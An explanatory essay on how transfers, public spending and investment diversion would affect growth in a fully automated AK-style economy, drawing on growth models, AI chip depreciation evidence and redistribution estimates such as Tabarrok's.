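# Transfers, Public Spending and Reinvestment in an Automated Economy

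## Why the division of output matters more once machines do the work

A society uses the goods and services it produces in a year in three main ways. Households consume some, such as food, housing, travel and entertainment. Governments use some to run schools, courts and armies, a use economists call public consumption. The rest is investment, meaning new factories, power stations, computers and robots, including those that replace worn-out ones. The investment share, s, is the fraction of a year's gross output that goes to investment, where "gross" means before any deduction for wear.

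In rich countries today, the share of output that is invested, s, has little effect on long-run growth. It would matter more if artificial intelligence (AI) and robots came to do most of the work, because output could then be used to build more machines to do that work. People who own little capital would also receive a shrinking share of total income, which would give them good reason to vote for taxes on capital, universal incomes and larger public services. All of these can shift output from investment to consumption.

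The size of a government's budget is a poor guide to how much output it moves from investment to consumption. Much government spending consists of transfers, such as pensions, for which nobody supplies anything in return. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the American national accounts, treats public services and public investment as contributions to output and lists social benefits separately. A transfer by itself uses up no output. Suppose a government takes $100 from a shareholder who would have bought computer servers with it, and gives the money to a retired driver. If the driver spends it on restaurant meals, $100 of output has moved from investment to consumption. If the driver saves it and the savings pay for servers, only the ownership of the servers has changed. If the shareholder would have spent the $100 on champagne, investment doesn't fall whether the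 driver spends the money or saves it. The diversion (output moved from investment to consumption, as a share of gross output) can therefore be much smaller than the transfers that cause it. A government also diverts nothing when it taxes private investors and builds power stations of equal value.

### Investment while labour is scarce

Economists once thought that investment and growth rose and fell together. In the models that Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar published in 1939 and 1946, a country with idle workers could double its growth rate by doubling its saving rate. In his Nobel lecture, *Growth Theory and After*, Solow (1987) recalled that he had found this implausible. In his own model of the 1950s, he dropped the assumption that a given amount of output always needs the same amount of capital, and allowed for diminishing returns.

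Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, illustrates diminishing returns with laptops. Giving a billion excellent laptops to the workers who would gain most from them would raise world output. A second billion would still help somewhat. After ten billion, another billion would make almost no difference, because nobody would be left to use them.

Suppose a country permanently raises the share of output it invests. At first, its stock of machines grows faster, and so does output. But each additional machine adds less output than the one before, and more machines wear out as the stock grows. Eventually the higher investment is only just enough to replace worn-out machines and equip a workforce whose productivity is rising at its usual pace. Solow concluded that the country grows faster for a time and reaches a higher level of output, but that its permanent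 growth rate depends entirely on technical progress.

If 1 percent more capital raises output by a third of a percent, halving the investment share lowers output per worker by about 29 percent in the long run, though growth returns to its old rate. These figures are illustrative and don't come from a published study.

All of this depends on labour being a bottleneck, which some economists have denied. Thomas Piketty argued that capital has long been able to replace labour. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, think he was wrong about the past, and their evidence is strong. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which strongly suggests that capital is a poor substitute for labour in the United States. They also note that if capital could already replace labour, each improvement in technology could have raised the growth rate permanently, but growth in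 the leading economies has been roughly steady for centuries.

### Investment when machines can replace labour

Full automation removes the bottleneck. Once machines can do, or closely substitute for, all the work that production needs, a new laptop can come with a new machine worker to use it. Doubling the stock of machines then doubles output. Economists write this as

Y = AK,

where Y is a year's gross output, K is the capital stock and A is the output that each unit of capital yields in a year. They call such an economy an AK economy. Its growth rate follows in a few steps. Investment adds sY, which equals sAK, to the capital stock. Depreciation, δ, is the fraction of capital that wears out or becomes obsolete each year, so it removes δK. The net addition is (sA − δ)K. Dividing by K gives the growth rate of capital, and since output is proportional to capital, output grows at the same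 rate:

g = sA − δ.

Suppose a capital stock worth $100 trillion yields $100 trillion of output a year, so that A is 1. If people invest 40 percent of output, they build $40 trillion of new capital. If 10 percent of the old stock wears out, the net gain is $30 trillion, and the economy grows by 30 percent a year. If they invest only 20 percent, the net gain is $10 trillion and growth is 10 percent. Halving the investment share therefore cuts the growth rate by two thirds for as long as the lower share lasts, whereas it caused only a one-time drop in the level of output when labour was scarce.

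*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) compares long-run growth when capital and labour are poor substitutes with growth when they are good ones. If there is no depreciation, the workforce is constant and labour's productivity rises at a steady rate, two rates matter: that steady rate and sA, the share of output invested times the productivity of capital. Output grows at the lower of the two when capital and labour are poor substitutes, and at the higher once they become good substitutes. Rich countries have generally saved enough that labour's productivity growth has been the lower rate, which is why their investment shares have mattered so little to long-run growth.

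An AK economy can still grow slowly if A is low. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, estimated what fast growth would take by treating AI workers as capital. They put the cost of an AI system that does one person's work at about $15,000, based on the price of computing hardware and a rough estimate of how much computation a human brain performs. At that price, growth passes 30 percent a year if about 20 percent of output is invested, which is in line with historical saving rates in Western countries. At $30,000 per AI worker, the required share rises to about 32 percent.

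Depreciation is a weak point in this calculation. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that capital loses far less than 30 percent of its value each year. Trammell and Patel report that 5 to 10 percent was once a common rule of thumb, but they cite an estimate of 30 percent for the graphics processors that run AI. If the whole capital stock wore out that quickly, then on Erdil and Besiroglu's other figures people would have to invest about 40 percent of output to reach the same growth, and half of that investment would go to replacing worn-out capital.

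Better technology can raise A year after year, and Trammell and Korinek show that growth then keeps accelerating even at a constant investment share. But land and other natural resources are in fixed supply, and if production requires them, they eventually replace labour as the bottleneck. Their owners receive only about 5 percent of world income today, by the estimate that Trammell and Patel use, so this limit may be a long way off.

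### How likely explosive growth is

Explosive growth means growth of about 30 percent a year or more. Davidson chose this figure because it is ten times the roughly 3 percent a year the world economy has grown since 1900. At that rate, output would double every two or three years instead of every 20 to 30. Erdil and Besiroglu count growth as explosive only if a year's world output exceeds 130 percent of its highest level in any earlier year, so that a rebound from a disaster does not count.

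Opinions differ widely on how likely widespread automation is to lead to explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of both happening this century at about even, and Davidson in 2021 put them at 10 percent or more. Most economists don't expect it. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists to suppose that AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Even then, the median forecast for US growth by 2050 was 3.5 percent a year. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, of the same title, gives the economists' 80 percent range as 1 to 7 percent. Some economists pointed out that no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth, and others that power plants and data centres take years to build.

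Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive, so faster progress in AI might not settle the dispute.

Automating most tasks may not be enough to make growth explode. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models production as a chain of essential tasks in which the scarcest one limits the total, so total output stays finite even if the output of every other task is unlimited. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people must still decide which matrix to invert. If automation continues as it has since 1950, growth in Jones and Tonetti's model reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth in the model explodes around 2060, but only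 once the last of these limiting tasks is automated.

The survey and the explosive-growth literature therefore partly concern different scenarios. Economists who forecast 3.5 percent were picturing AI that outperforms people at most tasks, and many of them could accept that growth would be much faster if machines could do everything. But objections about energy, chips and construction times would still apply under full automation. They are in effect claims that A would be low or slow to rise. Explosive growth is best treated as a conditional scenario that requires full automation, cheap machines and enough investment to multiply them.

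### Who would want transfers

Under full automation, the share of income that people earn as wages falls towards zero. The number of human workers changes slowly while machine workers multiply, so people do an ever smaller part of the total work. If total income grows from 100 to 10,000 while total wages stay at 60, the wage share falls from 60 percent to 0.6 percent, even though nobody has taken a pay cut.

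Trammell and Korinek work through several cases for what could happen to wages. If machines are good but imperfect substitutes for people, wages can rise quickly even as their share of output falls towards zero. If machines are perfect substitutes and nothing else is scarce, wages stagnate. If land or another fixed resource becomes scarce, wages can fall towards zero. So demand for transfers could come from people whose living standards hold steady while machine owners' incomes double every few years, as well as from people who are destitute.

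Instead of wages, people would have whatever capital they own, and ownership of capital is far more uneven than the ability to work. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) give the basic reason, which is that each person has exactly one brain but can accumulate capital without limit and leave it to heirs.

Trammell and Patel collect figures on American inequality. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. In 2022, 42 percent held no stocks. Of the public company shares that American households owned in 2023, the richest 1 percent held 54 percent, the next 9 percent held 39 percent, and the bottom half held 1 percent. On the Gini scale, where 0 means perfect equality and 1 means that one person has everything, the US scores 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth.

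If all income came from capital and each kind of capital became equally productive, income would become about as unequal as wealth is now. For comparison, the highest national Gini coefficient for income on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel expect income to be even more unequal than wealth is now, because the poorest half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes, and a cheap house contributes nothing to making or running robots. If income instead followed the ownership of public shares, the poorest half would receive 1 percent of it. This is too extreme to be a forecast, because it leaves out housing, private businesses and existing public pensions, but it shows how many voters would gain from redistribution.

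A universal basic income, a regular and unconditional payment to every member of society, already has some public support. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026, 48 percent of the public supported it, against 37 percent of the economists. Most adults still work, and support would probably be higher if they lost their wages. That support would matter politically only as long as elections decide policy.

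Transfers of this kind would tend to reduce investment. People who live mainly on wages save less of their income than people who live mainly on capital, according to research that Trammell and Korinek cite. Without redistribution, automation would therefore raise the investment share by shifting income towards those who save most, and redistribution would bring it back down. Trammell and Patel still favour taxing capital, but accept that under full automation a lower saving rate means a lower growth rate.

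That leaves two questions. How much output would voters with little capital divert from investment, given that recipients save some of what they receive and owners would have consumed some of what they pay? And how much would that diversion reduce growth?

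## How much growth a given diversion costs

Voters and governments will decide how large a diversion is. Its effect on growth can then mostly be calculated, though it depends heavily on how long machines last and whether growth is steady or accelerating.

### From a transfer to a diversion

When a government moves a dollar from one person to another, investment falls by the difference between what the recipient spends out of the extra dollar and what the payer would have spent out of it. For a transfer worth a share T of output,

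diversion = T × (r − p),

where r is the fraction of an extra dollar that recipients spend on consumption and p is the fraction that payers would have spent.

Suppose a government transfers 20 percent of output from machine owners to everyone else. The recipients spend 90 cents of each extra dollar, whereas the owners would have spent 40 cents and invested 60. The recipients' consumption rises by 18 percent of output and the owners' falls by 8 percent, so the diversion is 10 percent of output, half the size of the transfer. If the owners were so rich that the transfer didn't change their spending, the diversion would be 18 percent.

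The same formula applies to public services. Suppose a government taxes owners to pay for something that no household would have bought, such as a larger army. Then r is 1, and a programme costing 20 percent of output diverts 12 percent. Free medical care is closer to a cash transfer, because people who no longer pay for a doctor can spend or save the money.

Some transfers can raise investment instead of diverting money from it. Trammell and Korinek describe a model by Jeffrey Sachs and Laurence Kotlikoff in which young people save half of their wages, while the old live off their investments and consume everything they own. Automation in this model moves income from the young to the old, so investment falls, and eventually so does output. A transfer from old to young would therefore raise investment. But the model's savers are wage earners, and in practice the rich have tended to save more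 than the poor. Trammell and Patel leave open whether that will continue.

The formula assumes that owners save a fixed share of what they keep, but that share may depend on how the government raises the money.

### Measuring the cost in years

An AK economy grows at the rate g = sA − δ. If each dollar of capital yields 50 cents of output a year (A = 0.5), people invest 60 percent of output (s = 0.6) and 5 percent of capital wears out each year (δ = 0.05), the economy grows by 25 percent a year. Diverting 10 percent of output from investment lowers the investment share to 50 percent and growth to 20 percent.

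These figures are illustrative and don't come from a published study. For comparison, Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a computer model of AI and the world economy, starts with $110 trillion of output and $450 trillion of capital, or about $0.24 of output per dollar of capital. Setting A at 0.5 therefore assumes that automation roughly doubles this figure.

Any permanent difference in growth rates, however small, eventually produces an enormous gap in output, so the size of the gap is a poor measure of how serious a diversion is. If a diversion lowers growth from 25 to 20 percent a year, output after 18 years is only about 40 times its starting level, rather than 100 times.

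A better measure is how much longer people wait for the same prosperity. If growth compounds continuously at g percent a year, output takes about 460/g years to rise a hundredfold (the natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6). A diversion that lowers growth from 25 to 20 percent lengthens this wait from about 18 years to about 23, a delay of between four and five years. A thousandfold rise comes about seven years later, and in both cases the wait is a quarter longer.

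A diversion reasonably counts as trimming growth if it adds a modest fraction to the wait, and as slowing growth if it multiplies the wait. The line between the two is a matter of judgment, but a wait 50 percent longer is a convenient threshold because growth then falls by a third, which happens when the diversion takes a third of net investment (the investment left after replacing worn-out capital). In the example, net investment is 50 percent of output, so a diversion would count as slowing growth only if it reached about 17 percent of output.

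How long a diversion lasts also matters. If this one lasted only five years, the economy would end up permanently one year behind. If it were permanent, total consumption would start out 25 percent higher than without it, but would fall behind within about four and a half years because the economy would grow more slowly.

### When the same diversion stops growth

Suppose that A is 0.6, people again invest 60 percent of output, and 30 percent of capital wears out each year. Growth is 6 percent. Diverting 10 percent of output lowers sA to 0.3, which only just covers depreciation, so the economy permanently stops growing. The same diversion set the earlier economy back by less than five years, even though each dollar of capital yielded less there and the investment share was the same.

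The difference comes from how much output goes to replacing machines. That share is δ/A, the time a machine takes to produce output worth its own cost divided by the time it lasts. With A at 0.5 and δ at 0.05, a machine covers its cost in two years and lasts 20 years, so replacement takes 10 percent of output. With A at 0.6 and δ at 0.3, a machine covers its cost in 20 months and lasts 40 months, so replacement takes half of output. In the second case, people who invest 60 percent of output have only 10 percent left for expansion, and the diversion takes all of it.

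The table gives the growth rate in three economies and the time each takes to grow a hundredfold. The middle column uses the earlier example of an economy that grows by 30 percent a year.

| Diversion (percent of output) | A = 0.5, s = 0.6, δ = 0.05 | A = 1, s = 0.4, δ = 0.1 | A = 0.6, s = 0.6, δ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25%, 18 years | 30%, 15 years | 6%, 77 years |
| 5 | 22.5%, 20 years | 25%, 18 years | 3%, 154 years |
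| 10 | 20%, 23 years | 20%, 23 years | 0%, never |
| 20 | 15%, 31 years | 10%, 46 years | −6%, never |

A fast-growing economy can still be sensitive to diversion. The economy in the middle column grows fastest at first, but a 10 percent diversion lengthens its wait by half, because it invests less and each diverted dollar would have yielded more.

### How long AI hardware lasts

Estimates of the life of an AI chip range from one year to nine. Part of the disagreement is about physical wear. *GATE* assumes that computing hardware depreciates by 30 percent a year and other capital by 6.5 percent. It bases the 30 percent figure on Titan, an American supercomputer whose 18,688 graphics processors (GPUs) ran for an average of 2.8 years before failing, although replacements installed in 2017 lasted longer. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* quotes an unnamed Google architect who estimated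 that heavily used GPUs last one to two years, and three at most.

Records from newer machines point to much slower wear. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) reports that an American computing centre with more than 1,000 Nvidia GPUs physically replaced only six, or 0.36 percent a year for one model and 0.82 percent for its successor. GPUs at the French supercomputer Jean Zay do intensive work for five to six years and lighter work for several more, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026). These records are better evidence than one architect's remark or a machine from 2012, and 30 percent a year looks far too high as a measure of wear.

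Chips also lose value because better ones appear. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) collected second-hand prices up to March 2026 and found that Nvidia's V100 had lost 99.4 percent of its value since its release in 2018, an average of about 48 percent a year. The A100 had lost 84.2 percent since 2020, an average of about 27 percent a year.

Putting such figures straight into the growth formula would be a mistake. If a new chip does the same work for half the price, an old chip loses half its value but still does as much work as before, and its owner can replace it for half the money. Anyone who counts the lost value in δ should count the cheaper replacement as a rise in A. *GATE* models the two separately, with a fixed fraction of its computing stock disappearing each year and each dollar spent on new hardware buying more computation as chips improve.

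Obsolescence destroys capacity only when owners switch off working chips. According to Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), that happens once the electricity and cooling for an old chip cost more than its output earns, which makes the chip almost worthless. So far this point has come late. Zeoli notes that the big cloud companies retired three older Nvidia models after about seven to nine years, none of them because the chips had stopped working. Scarcity can also prolong a chip's life. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, prices for one-year rental contracts on Nvidia's H100 rose 40 percent from their October 2025 low, although most observers before late 2025 had expected rents to fall steeply.

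Companies' accounts mostly assume that AI chips last five or six years. The investor Michael Burry calls that too long and estimated that big technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028 (Fortune, 2025). Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, was not persuaded that the companies' estimates were unreasonable. Li Jia (2026), in *AI支出热潮是否正在埋下“贬值定时炸弹”？*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, reports that Amazon has cut its assumption from six years to five, while Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet still use six. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, cautions that an old chip that still works doesn't prove that the investment earned enough. This caution also applies to whole economies, because growth depends on both how long machines last and how much they yield.

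*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) gives an optimistic picture of yield, finding that a new data centre's revenues and profits typically exceed its cost after only a few quarters. That would leave plenty of output for expansion even if chips lasted only three years. But these earnings come from a boom in which computing is scarce, and may not last once machines are plentiful.

By a rough calculation, the effect of a diversion on growth depends heavily on how long equipment lasts. Li puts about two thirds of a data centre's cost in equipment. If the remaining third lasts 20 years and the whole economy's capital wears out as a data centre's does, depreciation is about 13 percent a year when equipment lasts six years and about 24 percent when it lasts three. With A at 0.5 and an investment share of 60 percent, a 10 percent diversion cuts growth from 17 to 12 percent in the six-year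 case and lengthens the wait for a hundredfold rise from 27 to 38 years. In the three-year case, growth falls from 6 percent to 1 and the wait rises from 77 years to about 460. The evidence on wear favours the longer life.

Even the six-year calculation is somewhat pessimistic for a fast-growing economy, because most of its machines are new. If every machine works for exactly six years and the stock grows by 25 percent a year, only about 7 percent of the stock retires each year, compared with 17 percent when the stock isn't growing. This advantage disappears as growth slows, so it doesn't help an economy whose investment only just covers replacement.

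### When growth accelerates

So far A has been constant. If machines also do research, a larger stock of machines may keep improving technology, so that A rises with capital. A simple way to write this is A = BK^φ, where B is a constant and φ measures how strongly more capital raises productivity. Ignoring depreciation, the capital stock then grows according to

dK/dt = sBK^(1+φ).

When φ is above zero, the growth rate itself rises as capital accumulates. The time needed to go from an initial stock K₀ to any larger stock K₁ is

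t = (K₀^(−φ) − K₁^(−φ)) / (φsB).

The investment share s appears only in the denominator, so every wait is proportional to 1/s. Cutting investment by a fifth, say from 50 to 40 percent of output, makes each wait a quarter longer (1/0.8 = 1.25). This holds for any positive φ, whether the wait is for a doubling or a millionfold rise.

Suppose φ is 0.2 and capital at first grows by 10 percent a year when 50 percent of output is invested. Output then takes about 27 years to rise a hundredfold, compared with about 33 years if the investment share is 40 percent. Taken literally, the equation makes output infinite after 50 years in the first case and 62.5 in the second. Physical limits would intervene long before that, but under this equation the lower share never delays reaching a given level of output by more than 12.5 years. In an AK economy, the delay keeps growing for as long as the diversion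 lasts.

Accelerating growth also means that early diversions cause much longer delays than late ones. When capital is growing by 100 percent a year, the equation implies that output will become infinite in five years. If people start investing a fifth less only at that point, they delay this by at most 15 months. A transfer programme that would have caused a delay of several years at the start of the acceleration causes only a very short one at this stage.

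Depreciation matters most at the beginning. Suppose new investment adds 12 percent to the capital stock each year and 10 percent wears out, so capital grows by 2 percent. Cutting investment by a fifth reduces the addition to 9.6 percent, and the stock starts to shrink. Growth then never begins to accelerate unless some outside improvement in technology starts it. Once growth is well under way, the same depreciation is too small to matter.

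### When something else sets the pace

Both kinds of calculation assume that more investment brings more growth. If energy, research or some other input limits growth instead, a diversion may reduce it by less than calculated.

Suppose production in the AK economy that could grow by 25 percent a year needs energy in fixed proportion to output, and the energy supply grows by 10 percent a year whatever people do. Output then can't grow faster than 10 percent a year, and an investment share of only 30 percent is enough to reach that rate. The other 30 percent of output that the economy invests adds machines that have no power, so diverting all of it to consumption wouldn't slow growth.

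In practice, energy supply also depends on investment, because power stations are capital. If the diverted money would have built power stations, growth falls even if data centres remain fully funded. The effect on growth then depends as much on which investment is lost as on how much.

Technical progress can also determine the growth rate. Trammell and Korinek describe a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which production needs equipment, labour and land, and capital can serve as equipment or as robots. The cost of capital's services halves every two years. When robots become cheaper than people, growth rises from 4.3 percent a year to 45 percent. In their simplified version of the model, the long-run growth rate depends on the speed of technical progress and on land's share of income, but not on the investment share.

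In this model, even a large diversion from investment would only slightly delay explosive growth. In the long run, cutting the investment share by a fifth has the same effect on output as making technology 20 percent worse. Technology that doubles every two years makes up that difference in about eight months, so the economy is permanently about eight months behind where it would otherwise have been.

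The result depends on technology improving by itself. If progress requires research funding, a diversion can slow it. The default settings of *GATE* imply a weak effect. Progress in hardware efficiency rises with research spending to the power 0.14, so cutting spending by a fifth slows progress by only about 3 percent. The effect is small partly because more money adds few researchers. AI researchers would probably be easier to add, which would make progress more sensitive to funding.

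Building quickly is also expensive. In *GATE*, adding 10 percent to the stock of ordinary capital in a year costs 10.5 percent of the stock's value, but adding 50 percent costs 62.5 percent. Costs rise more steeply for AI chips because chip factories take around two years to build. Each extra dollar invested in a year therefore adds less capital than the one before, so diverting some of the money reduces growth by less than it would if costs were constant. With *GATE*'s formula for ordinary capital, the 10 percent diversion in the AK example lowers growth by about 4 percentage points instead of 5. But growth is also slower before the diversion, so the wait for a hundredfold rise still lengthens by 23 percent.

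### What the GATE model shows

*GATE*, from the research group Epoch AI, is the most detailed attempt to model how the split between consumption and investment would change as AI automates work. In the model, a single planner acting for a representative household divides each year's output among consumption, ordinary capital, computing hardware, hardware research and software research. More computing power automates more tasks and supplies more "digital workers", which raises output and leaves more to divide the following year. As automation spreads, the model gradually comes to behave like an AK economy.

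The planner chooses the path that gives the household the greatest total benefit from consumption over time, with later benefits discounted at 5 percent a year. A second setting, 1.45 by default, determines how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people grow richer, and corresponds to a willingness to shift consumption over time (σ) of about 0.7. In the AK economy with A at 0.5 and δ at 0.05, a planner with these preferences would invest about 65 percent of output, so the 60 percent in the example is high by today's standards but not absurd.

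In the model in Potlogea and Ho's *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025), the planner immediately puts about 24 percent of world output, some $25 trillion a year, into AI. Growth can pass 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks, and 30 percent a year at around 50 to 70 percent. Actual investment is far lower. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts American spending on AI data centres, hardware and networking at 1.4 percent of US output in early 2026. Potlogea and Ho suggest several reasons for the gap, including that investors may expect governments to tax high returns from AI.

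None of the published runs tests a diversion directly. The closest one assumes that the planner undervalues research and is unsure how much AI will be able to automate. AI investment then starts at about 15 percent of world output instead of 24. If all investment fell by the same proportion and stayed lower, every wait would be 60 percent longer under the equation for accelerating growth, which is enough to count as slowing growth.

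When Potlogea and Ho also assumed that workers who lose their jobs to AI can't move to other tasks, growth was still 12 percent a year with 40 percent of tasks automated, and still became explosive near full automation. This suggests that growth can become explosive despite a large fall in investment. But the run changes three things at once, so it's unclear how much of the slowdown comes from lower investment.

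*GATE* may understate growth because it leaves out general improvements in productivity. They were omitted partly because they could produce the accelerating growth described above, with consumption rising without limit, which the planner's calculation can't easily handle. Epoch AI, in its announcement of *GATE* (2025), called the immediate jump in AI investment unrealistic and advised against reading the results as precise predictions.

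The model has a single household, which has no reason to tax itself, so conflict between owners and everyone else can't arise. In a review that Epoch AI published, the economist Ben Golub urged the group to add investment taxes and subsidies. He thought this would be easy and that such policies could greatly affect how soon automation arrives.

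## How large the transfers would be

The size of the transfers depends on what people without capital think they are owed. Some might want a fixed standard of living, say $12,000 a year at today's prices. Others might want the income they would have had without AI, which would have grown slowly. Still others might want a fixed share of total output, so that they grow richer as fast as the owners of machines.

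In an economy that grows by 2 percent a year, these demands stay close together for a long time. A basic income that starts at 20 percent of output and rises only with prices is still 16 percent of output after ten years. If output grows by 25 percent a year, the same payment falls to about 2 percent of output after ten years and to about a fifth of 1 percent after twenty. Recipients can still buy as much as before, but someone with no other income, who began with a fifth of the average income, has about a fiftieth of it after ten years. Nobody knows whether voters would accept that.

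*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) explores the same tension in a model with two groups of workers, those whom AI makes more productive and those whom it replaces. Because total output rises, a tax on the first group can leave both better off. But a government that promises to hold the ratio of their after-tax incomes constant has to keep raising the tax as AI spreads, because their pre-tax incomes continue to diverge. Under full automation the tax would eventually stop rising, because once wages are negligible, a constant tax on owners keeps the ratio constant.

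### Keeping workers on their old path

The economist Alex Tabarrok calculated in September 2026 what it would take to keep workers, as a group, on the path they would have followed without AI. He summarised the paper in Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?*, a post on the blog he writes with Tyler Cowen. Without AI, he assumes, output per person grows by 2 percent a year and labour receives 60 percent of it. If AI raises growth to g and labour's share changes to L, the transfer that workers need after n years, as a share of output, is

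0.60 × (1.02 / (1 + g))ⁿ − L.

The term before the minus sign is the old income as a share of the larger economy. With growth of 10 percent a year, output after ten years is more than twice what it would otherwise have been, so 28 percent of it equals 60 percent of the smaller total.

Tabarrok applies this to three views of the next ten years. The pessimistic view follows the economist Daron Acemoglu and holds that AI can replace little labour profitably. Growth is 2.1 percent, labour's share falls to 56.6 percent, and workers need a transfer of 2.7 percent of output. In the view closest to Tabarrok's own, growth of 4.1 percent more than makes up for a fall in labour's share to 51.4 percent, so workers need no transfer. The third view follows Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic. Machines displace three quarters of labour income and leave labour with 22.9 percent of output, but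 growth is 10 percent, so a transfer of 5.3 percent of output is enough.

Some workers could suffer large losses that these totals don't show. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme scenario for 2030 in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work. Output is 32 percent higher than without AI, but labour's share falls from 60 to 45 percent, so total labour income barely changes. Managers, professionals, and sales and office staff together lose 31 percent of their income, while other workers gain nearly as much. Making up the loss would cost about 9 percent of output, roughly as much as Social Security and Medicare combined.

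Korinek and colleagues know of no precedent for compensation on that scale after a technological change. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, thinks this is too gloomy, because over ten years many of the affected workers would retire and young people would choose other occupations. He also notes that US unemployment benefits reached about 2.5 percent of output in 2020, and that Britain paid slaveowners about 5 percent of a year's output when it abolished slavery. However, both sums were well below 9 percent, and neither was a permanent expense.

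Compensation is hardest when AI replaces people without making the economy much richer. In a less favourable scenario from Korinek and colleagues, output in 2030 is only 7.2 percent higher than without AI, and compensating cognitive workers takes 84 percent of the gain. That compensation is about 6 percent of output, less than in the extreme scenario, but it leaves only 16 percent of the gain for everyone else.

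### When wages disappear

None of Tabarrok's three scenarios reaches full automation, so the table sets labour's share to zero in his formula. It gives the transfer, as a percentage of output, that keeps former wage earners on their old path if wages have fallen to zero by the year shown.

| Yearly growth with AI | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
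| 5 percent | 55 | 52 | 45 | 34 |
| 10 percent | 48 | 41 | 28 | 13 |
| 20 percent | 37 | 27 | 12 | 2 |
| 30 percent | 29 | 18 | 5 | 0.5 |

Transfers would be most expensive if full automation came with only moderate growth. Explosive growth would make it cheap to replace every wage in the country, but only after some years. The need for transfers is greatest when wages vanish, and the earlier that happens, the less time output has had to grow.

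The figures in the left-hand columns are probably too high, because it takes time to build the machines that would take over all the work. Suppose labour's share falls in a straight line from 60 percent to zero over ten years while output grows by 30 percent a year. Workers need no transfer for more than eight years, because their shrinking share of a fast-growing total still exceeds their old income. The transfer they need then rises to 5 percent of output in the tenth year and declines after that.

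Much of this money would only maintain existing consumption. Suppose that before automation workers receive 60 of every 100 units of output and spend 54 of them, while owners receive 40 and spend 16. Investment is then 30. If owners come to receive all 100 and still spend 40 percent of their income, investment doubles to 60. A transfer of 60 units to the former workers brings it back to 30. This diverts 30 percent of output from investment compared with an automated economy without transfers, but leaves investment at the same share of output as before automation. A basic income paid on top of wages is different because it can push consumption above its old share.

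The table also takes growth as given, but early transfers slow growth and so take longer to shrink as a share of output. Suppose all wages vanish overnight in the AK economy that would grow by 25 percent a year with an investment share of 60 percent. The government replaces the wages in full and raises the payments by 2 percent a year. Diverting 30 percent of output to these payments cuts growth to 10 percent in the first year. But output still grows faster than the payments, and growth recovers to about 20 percent by the tenth year. The payments then take 18 percent of output, instead of the 8 percent they would take if growth had stayed at 25 percent. In the long run, the economy is a little under five years behind where it would have been without the transfers.

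If the government had promised 60 percent of output instead, growth would have stayed at 10 percent permanently. If the economy grows by less than 2 percent a year once the payments begin, it never outgrows them, because the promised payments rise faster than output. This calculation is illustrative and doesn't come from a published study, but it shows why the kind of promise can matter more than its initial size.

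Governments can also help workers by taxing them less. US payroll taxes raise about 6 percent of output, and Tabarrok suggests replacing them with a tax on consumption, which owners would pay too. He calculates that when labour's share is 45 percent, each dollar shifted leaves workers 55 cents better off. A shift worth 5 percent of output would therefore give workers 2.75 percent of output without raising total taxes.

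This method stops working when wages disappear, because no payroll tax is left to cut. *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor’s Share of Income*, by the American technology think tank ITIF, estimates that labour's share would have to fall from 57 percent to about 21 percent within ten years to keep US tax revenue below its starting level in dollars. ITIF considers that implausible, but under full automation the share would fall even further. At the 17 percent tax rate on labour income that ITIF uses, the government would lose revenue worth almost 10 percent of output. If transfers replaced pre-tax wages, recipients could keep paying these taxes. If transfers replaced only take-home pay, the government would have to raise the lost revenue elsewhere to keep its other spending at the same share of output.

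### Payments that keep pace with output

Indexation ties a payment to a measure such as prices, total output or the capital stock. The choice of measure determines which of the three demands a programme meets, and existing programmes use a mixture.

Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) write in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* that a new retiree's Social Security pension in the United States depends on the general level of wages, but afterwards rises only with prices. Official projections assume that Medicare spending per person roughly follows output per person in the long run. Because spending on many programmes does not fully keep up with output, faster growth shrinks the budget as a share of output. Dynan and colleagues estimate that if AI raised productivity growth by half a percentage point a year, federal debt after 30 years would be lower by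 39 percent of output, and slower-growing spending would account for 30 of those 39 points. They doubt that the full saving would occur, since Congress has usually let most other spending keep pace with output.

Full automation would turn a link to wages into a trap, because new pensions could stagnate or fall along with wages while output multiplied.

Growiec and colleagues consider tying a basic income to total output or to the capital stock. In an AK economy with A at 0.5, the two rules are equivalent because capital is worth two years' output, so a payment of 20 percent of output equals 10 percent of capital. They diverge when technology improves. If A doubles, output doubles but a payment of 10 percent of capital stays the same, so it falls to 10 percent of output. Under the equation for accelerating growth, with φ at 0.2, capital grows 46-fold while output grows a hundredfold, so a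 payment tied to capital would fall from 20 percent of output to about 9 percent. Voters who want a fixed share of output would therefore be better served by a link to output, or to capital income once nearly all income comes from capital.

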